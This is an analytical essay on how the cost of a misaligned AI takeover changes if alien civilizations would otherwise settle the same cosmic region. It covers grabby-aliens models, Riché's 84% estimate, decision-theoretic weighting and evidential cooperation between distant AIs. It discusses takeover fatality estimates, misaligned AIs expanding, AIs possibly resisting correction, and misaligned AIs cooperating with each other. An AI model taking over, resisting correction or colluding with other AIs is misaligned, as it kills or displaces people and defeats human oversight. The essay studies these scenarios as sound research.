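The second standard gives the least reason to care where an AI came from. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that favoring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. The same reasoning applies to AIs that aliens built. Outcomes could still differ enormously. One AI might run its region as a single mind, while another might make a trillion copies of itself. If every copy's preferences count separately, the second region could be worth a trillion times as much. But an AI's origin tells us little about which it would do, so outcomes from human-built and alien-built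 AIs are equally good only on average.

Human-specific goods include human friendships, human art and humanity's survival. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of living people on average and has about a 25% chance of causing extinction. The AI might spare people because it cared about them a little, or because others would compensate it. Greenblatt thinks a trillionth of future resources would be plenty to keep human civilization going. Whether an AI set aside that trillionth would hardly matter to someone who adds up value across the whole region, but it would matter a great deal to someone who cares most about humanity's survival. Barnett calls giving priority to humanity's survival "human species preservationism" and rejects it because it rules out from the start that an AI civilization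 could be equally valuable.

The fourth standard comes from people who study s-risks, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes as risks of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to the whole long-term future. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) treats the suffering that a misaligned AI could cause as the main worry about AI, ahead of human extinction or the loss of a flourishing civilization. By this standard, a region of paperclips is about as good as an empty one, and both may be better than a mostly happy civilization in which some people are in agony. Most misaligned outcomes could therefore be equally acceptable, and the comparison depends on the rare ones that contain more suffering.

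Rare outcomes can also dominate the first standard. Greenblatt guesses that the worst use of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good. Suppose an aligned future is worth 100, which makes the worst possible one worth −500, and nearly all misaligned futures are worth 1. Suppose also that one in ten failures is a near miss, and that one in 20 near misses by a species with feelings produces the worst possible future. If one in three alien species has feelings, the chance of that future is 0.5% for a human-made misaligned AI and about 0.17% for an alien-made one.

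The two AIs' futures are then both worth 1 in more than 99% of cases. But the average is about −1.5 for the human-made AI, which is worse than an empty region, and about +0.2 for the alien-made one, which is slightly better. If some near misses by species with feelings were worth 50, the human-made AI's average would match the alien-made one's once these good outcomes made up about 51% of such near misses, and above that share would exceed it. For someone who cares only about preventing extreme suffering, good near misses would not help, and the human-made AI would remain three times as dangerous as the alien-made one.

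## What an AI takeover costs if aliens would settle the same region

An AI that takes over Earth and then settles the region keeps out anyone who would have come later. The takeover prevents the future humanity could have had there and, if aliens would have come, whatever they would have made. How much is lost by keeping aliens out depends on how common expanding civilizations are and how many of them have lost control of their own AI.

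### How common expanding civilizations might be

Nobody has observed aliens, so estimates come from models of how often civilizations arise and how fast they spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they hold and keep it unless another civilization displaces them. The model has three parameters: how often such civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and how many "hard steps" evolution must pass to produce one.

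A step in the evolution of an advanced civilization is hard if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce an advanced civilization as one that lasts 5 billion years, roughly Earth's span. The smallest stars shine for trillions of years. If their planets can support advanced life, most civilizations should appear in the distant future, which would make humanity unusually early.

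To explain why humanity appeared so early, Hanson and his coauthors propose that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in their territory. Any civilization that finds itself in empty space would then have to be early.

The empty sky also suggests that expanding civilizations spread fast, because fast expanders arrive soon after their light does and observers rarely see them coming. Consider a civilization that starts expanding a billion light-years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If it spreads at half the speed of light, its light reaches Earth a billion years before its probes do. At 90% of light speed, the gap is only 111 million years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They estimate that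 our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Both of the main assumptions have critics. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard-steps model, and assumes that galaxies launch self-copying probes at a constant rate. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the probes travel at a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one per billion would be enough.

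In Kipping's formula, the filled share of the universe is 1 − e^(−*k*λ), where λ is the probes' launch rate and *k* depends on their speed and the starting time. The universe is half full when *k*λ is 0.69 and 99.9% full when it is 6.9. Since the launch rate has to be only ten times higher to go from one to the other, a fairly small error in estimating how often civilizations arise could completely change the estimated share.

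The other assumption is that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that AI-run expansion may be quiet. If so, we can infer little from the empty sky about how fast civilizations spread, as Hanson and his coauthors acknowledge.

The answer also depends on how we reason from the fact that humans exist. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022, compares several approaches. Under the self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation, Cook is almost certain that many grabby civilizations will appear in our future light cone, the region that a signal from Earth could still reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, which favors hypotheses on which our situation is typical among observers, he is about 85% confident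 that there are none, but this result reverses for someone who is sure that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life.

Cook describes two scenarios in detail. The first best predicts what we observe. The second is the one a total utilitarian should bet on if their influence grows with the resources that a civilization from Earth would control.

| | Best fit to observations | Best bet for a total utilitarian |
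|---|---|---|
| Grabby civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe | About 7,000 | About 150 |
| Expansion speed | 80% of light speed | 85% of light speed |
| Share of civilizations like ours that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Share of our future light cone that a civilization from Earth would take | 0.1% | 31% |
| Median time until one is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

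Even in the second scenario, neighbors would limit a civilization from Earth to about half the volume it could settle without them.

### Where the 84% comes from

Even if aliens were common, they would not settle the whole region, because the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach before they arrived. Finnveden estimated in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) that aliens would occupy between 30% and 95% of the space if we did not.

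In the nine-post series *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) asks how much would be lost if humanity never settled space. The most specific estimate is in the fifth post, *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources*. Riché measured the area under a curve in one of Cook's plots and found that about 16% of the resources would go unclaimed, so aliens would claim the other 84%. Under Finnveden's more conservative model, 36% would go unclaimed and aliens would claim 64%.

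These figures are averages over many possible universes, from nearly empty to crowded, and the weights depend on which decision theory is used. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its choice brings about, while one following evidential decision theory considers everything its choice is evidence for. In a large enough universe, exact copies of the agent on distant planets face the same decision and make the same choice. A crowded universe contains more copies, so an agent following evidential decision theory has more at stake there and gives it more weight.

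Suppose an empty universe and a crowded one are equally likely. In the empty one, a civilization from Earth could take 10 units of resources, and aliens would recover none of them. In the crowded one, it could take only 1 unit, and aliens would recover 90% of it, but that universe contains 100 times as many copies of us. A causal reasoner weights the two universes 10 to 1 and expects aliens to recover about 8% of the resources, while an evidential reasoner weights them 10 to 100 and expects about 82%.

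The real estimates are just as sensitive. With purely causal reasoning, Riché finds that aliens would recover at most 50% in Cook's model and at most 1% in Finnveden's. But a causal reasoner who accepts the self-indication assumption, which Finnveden's calculation used, still gets the higher figures. The assumption already makes universes with more copies of us more probable, so it produces the same weights as evidential decision theory.

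Two adjustments have opposite effects. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth during the one to two billion years that it remains habitable, and settle the region instead. On the other hand, some stars would burn out during the delay before anyone settled the region. Riché guesses that there is a 30% chance that this delay matters and that, if it does, it would waste about 20% of the resources, which lowers the 84% to 79%.

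An astrobiologist objected to Riché that the origins of life, sentience and spacefaring civilization involve too many unknowns for such numbers to guide large donations. Riché replied that more uncertainty raises the estimate, because it moves some probability to crowded universes, which have the most weight. This is correct if the extra uncertainty extends to crowded universes, but only someone who already accepts the weights would be persuaded. Cook's simulations also include hard steps, so the challenge that Kipping mentions applies to the 84% too. The figure is better treated as one input to vary than as a measurement.

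### Three futures for the region

A simple model separates the effects of a takeover. It measures value by human standards and sets the value of aligned human expansion at 1. Per unit of resources, a misaligned human-made AI produces *m*, aligned aliens produce *a*, and a misaligned alien-made AI produces *n*. Aliens would recover a share *r* of the region if nobody from Earth expanded, and a share *p* of what they recovered would go to aligned civilizations. Without expansion from Earth, the region is then worth

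*r*[*pa* + (1 − *p*)*n*].

Let *r* = 0.84. Soares's guess that a third of advanced alien species fail at alignment gives *p* = 2/3 if successes and failures settle equally large volumes. For illustration, let *a* = 0.5 and *m* = *n* = 0. The region is then worth 0.84 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.28 if nobody from Earth expands. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Aligned human expansion | Misaligned human-made AI expands | Nobody from Earth expands |
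|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| All the aliens who come have misaligned AI (*p* = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned alien-made AI does harm (*n* = −0.2) | 1 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Aliens recover only 1% (*r* = 0.01) | 1 | 0 | 0.003 |

The loss from a takeover, compared with success, is 1 − *m*, which is 1 in every row. An AI from Earth that settled the whole region would keep aliens out whether or not it was aligned, so losing control of an expanding AI matters just as much if aliens would otherwise have come.

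Convergence affects a different comparison, between a takeover and no expansion from Earth. The cost of the takeover is then

*rp*(*a* − *m*) + *r*(1 − *p*)(*n* − *m*) − (1 − *r*)*m*.

The first term is the loss from displacing aligned aliens. The second is the loss from displacing misaligned alien-made AIs, and the third corrects for the part of the region that nobody else would have used. If misaligned outcomes converge in value, *n* equals *m* and the second term is zero. Displacing aligned aliens still loses the value they would have created, minus the value the AI creates instead. When *m* is 0, this loss is the full 0.28.

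With these values of *r* and *p*, raising *n*, the value of misaligned alien futures, by 0.1 adds 0.028 to the loss from a takeover. Raising *a*, the value of aligned alien futures, by the same amount adds twice as much, 0.056. In the most extreme version of the claim, *a*, *m* and *n* are all close to zero. A takeover would then be about as bad for the region as human extinction, and it would make almost no difference whether aliens existed.

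The share *p* depends on how many civilizations of each kind there are and how much space each one settles. If each misaligned AI took twice as much space as an aligned civilization, *p* would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 and the region would be worth 0.21. If half of the misaligned AIs never left home and aliens still recovered 84%, *p* would rise to 0.8 and the region would be worth 0.34.

Misaligned AIs built on Earth might also stay there. Riché points out that an AI needs less ability to destroy humanity than to destroy it and survive afterward. AI may automate intellectual work before it can do the physical work of maintaining its own hardware, and developers may train early AIs to care little about survival or the distant future. If an AI took over but never left Earth, the region would remain open to others and be worth 0.28 instead of 0. Even an AI that filled the Milky Way and stopped there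 would leave nearly all of the region to others, because the region probably contains many thousands of galaxies.

None of these numbers includes the harm to people alive today. An AI could kill everyone on Earth whether or not it expanded into space, and someone who cares mainly about people alive today has little reason to care who settles distant galaxies.

### Riché's formula

In Riché's three-case model, where a misaligned AI from Earth produces nothing of value, the expected value of the region is

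*U* = *S* · P(*A*|*S*) + (1 − *S*) · *C*.

*S* is the probability that a civilization or AI from Earth expands, P(*A*|*S*) is the probability that it is aligned if it expands, and *C* is the value of the region if nobody from Earth expands.

In Riché's optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI. An aligned AI always expands, and a misaligned one expands half the time. *S* is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and P(*A*|*S*) is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.667. To get *C*, Riché multiplies P(*A*|*S*) by a separate factor of 0.75. This factor is roughly the 84% times 90%, where the 90% is a guess at how much value other civilizations produce per unit of resources, relative to what humanity's would. *C* is therefore 0.5, and *U* is 0.625.

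We can then use the formula to compare different kinds of work. The table shows the value of moving one unit of probability from one outcome to another, with and without aliens.

| Aim | Change in probability | Value if *C* = 0.5 | Value without aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make expansion more likely, for example by preventing a deadly pandemic | From no expansion to expansion, with the same odds of alignment | 0.167 | 0.667 |
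| Keep a misaligned AI from expanding | From misaligned expansion to no expansion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Align the AI | From misaligned to aligned expansion | 1 | 1 |

If aliens would settle the same region, making expansion more likely is three quarters less valuable, and keeping a misaligned AI from expanding becomes worthwhile. The value of alignment doesn't change.

Riché also allows for probabilities near 0 or 1 being harder to shift than those in the middle. He multiplies the first two values by *S*(1 − *S*) and the third by P(*A*)(1 − P(*A*)), where P(*A*) is the 50% chance of alignment. With his optimistic inputs, the three values become 0.031, 0.094 and 0.25, so keeping a misaligned AI at home is worth 38% as much as alignment, down from 50%.

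Developers could try to keep a misaligned AI from settling space by training early AIs to prefer not to. They could remove this preference later if alignment succeeded and the AI still accepted correction. But if the rest of the AI's training failed, this part might fail too.

Riché's 0.5 is much higher than the 0.28 in the first model mainly because he assumes aligned aliens do nearly as well as humans. If *a* is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first model also gives 0.84 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.50. *C* should therefore be lower if aligned outcomes differ greatly.

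*C* also depends on humanity's own odds of alignment, on the assumption that aliens succeed about as often as we do. This matters most in Riché's pessimistic scenario, where humanity has a 1% chance of success. P(*A*|*S*) is then about 0.02 and *C* about 0.015. Stopping a misaligned AI from spreading into space seems nearly pointless in this scenario, because the aliens who would settle the region instead are expected to fail at alignment almost every time.

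Whether a low *C* is reasonable depends on why humanity's odds are so low. It is right if alignment is extremely hard for any species, but if humans are unusually careless, aliens should do better and *C* should be higher. With humanity's odds still at 1% but *C* at 0.28, keeping a misaligned AI on Earth is worth 0.28. Making expansion more likely is then worth 0.02 − 0.28 = −0.26, so expansion from Earth would on average make the region worse. This conclusion applies only to distant galaxies and leaves out everything that people on Earth would lose if humanity died out.

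### The exchange with John and MacAskill

In March 2025, Riché asked for the best arguments against his two premises, that aliens would claim most of the region and that they would do about as much good with it. He asked this in Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found the first premise plausible if other agents are within reach, but not the second. He reasoned that he could help steer humanity toward the futures he considered best but could not influence aliens, and that the best futures were far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the premise is about expected value, not control, and repeated that we don't know how ancestry affects the far future.

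John asked about building a misaligned AI and releasing it, which he thought was fairly similar to letting other civilizations take over. Riché disagreed, because alien civilizations have a chance of aligning their AI and a misaligned AI has already failed. The first model supports Riché's view as long as some of the aliens who come are aligned and produce something of value. Under its starting assumptions, the misaligned AI's future is worth 0 and the aliens' future is worth 0.28 on average. But if a misaligned alien-made AI would have taken the region, John's comparison is right, because the two outcomes are worth the same.

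MacAskill said that the possibility of alien settlement had for some time moved him toward favoring improving the future over preventing extinction. He asked whether it could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. Riché agreed that it could not, unless the universe is more crowded than he expects. In Riché's optimistic scenario, the value falls by a factor of four.

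MacAskill also doubted that we should treat humanity as a typical civilization. Suppose the future of a civilization from Earth has an expected value of *V*, which people's actions could raise or lower. It seems arbitrary to assign aliens *V* rather than one of the higher or lower values. If we can change our own prospects, we should also be able to conclude that they are better or worse than a random civilization's. Riché answered that this hardly matters if our actions change *V* by less than about 1%, but could matter a great deal for people who choose the values of the first superintelligent AI.

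MacAskill's objection also applies to *C*. If work on alignment raises P(*A*|*S*) from 0.667 to 0.8 while the aliens' prospects stay the same, making expansion more likely is worth 0.3 instead of 0.167. The argument that aliens could take humanity's place therefore weakens as humanity gets better at alignment.

### Trade and cooperation between distant AIs

Riché's estimate requires an evidential reasoner to consider only exact copies. But a choice can also be evidence about the choices of agents who reason in a similar way. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that such agents could cooperate without communicating. Each would act partly to promote the others' values, because its decision to help is evidence that the others will help too. Finnveden examines the consequences of this idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in *Implications of ECL*.

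Two distant AIs that both want as many paperclips as possible in the whole universe have little to offer each other, because each already does what the other wants. AIs with different goals can gain from trade if their regions suit different purposes. Suppose a paperclip AI can turn each star in its region into either 1 unit of paperclips or 3 units of pi calculations, while a pi AI in another region can turn each star into either 3 units of paperclips or 1 unit of pi calculations. Each AI gets 1 unit of what it wants per star if both pursue their own goals, and 3 units if each works for the other. If the regions were identical, the AIs would gain nothing by swapping.

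To cooperate, both AIs would have to reason alike and care about places they will never reach, but they need not have the same goals. Finnveden guesses that a person's decision is at least 10% as much evidence about what people with different values will decide as about what people with the same values will. He is less sure that human decisions are evidence about misaligned AIs' decisions. Two misaligned AIs might be better able to cooperate with each other, especially if similar training made them reason alike but left them with different goals.

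If AIs from different civilizations had the same goals, war at a shared border would be less likely and trade would be less useful. Two AIs that both want to make paperclips have no reason to fight over a star, since either would turn it into paperclips. A paperclip AI and an AI that wants to compute digits of pi must either bargain or fight over it.

For humans who accept this kind of reasoning, the values of distant aliens and AIs deserve some weight, which makes losing the region slightly less bad. Finnveden's older estimate is that about a third of the region is reachable only by a civilization from Earth. He would be surprised if the argument justified giving random alien values more than half the weight of our own. At that limit, even if aliens took the other two thirds, extinction would still forfeit at least 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or two thirds, of the region's value.

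He expects the effect on AI takeover to be small too. A takeover would benefit distant misaligned AIs only if they endorsed the new AI's goal. They would all gain from each takeover if they wanted the same thing, but almost none would if their goals vary widely.

Finnveden thinks the effect is larger for work that would make a misaligned AI treat alien civilizations better, by seeking deals that benefit both sides. He thinks cooperation of this kind could plausibly make such work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable.
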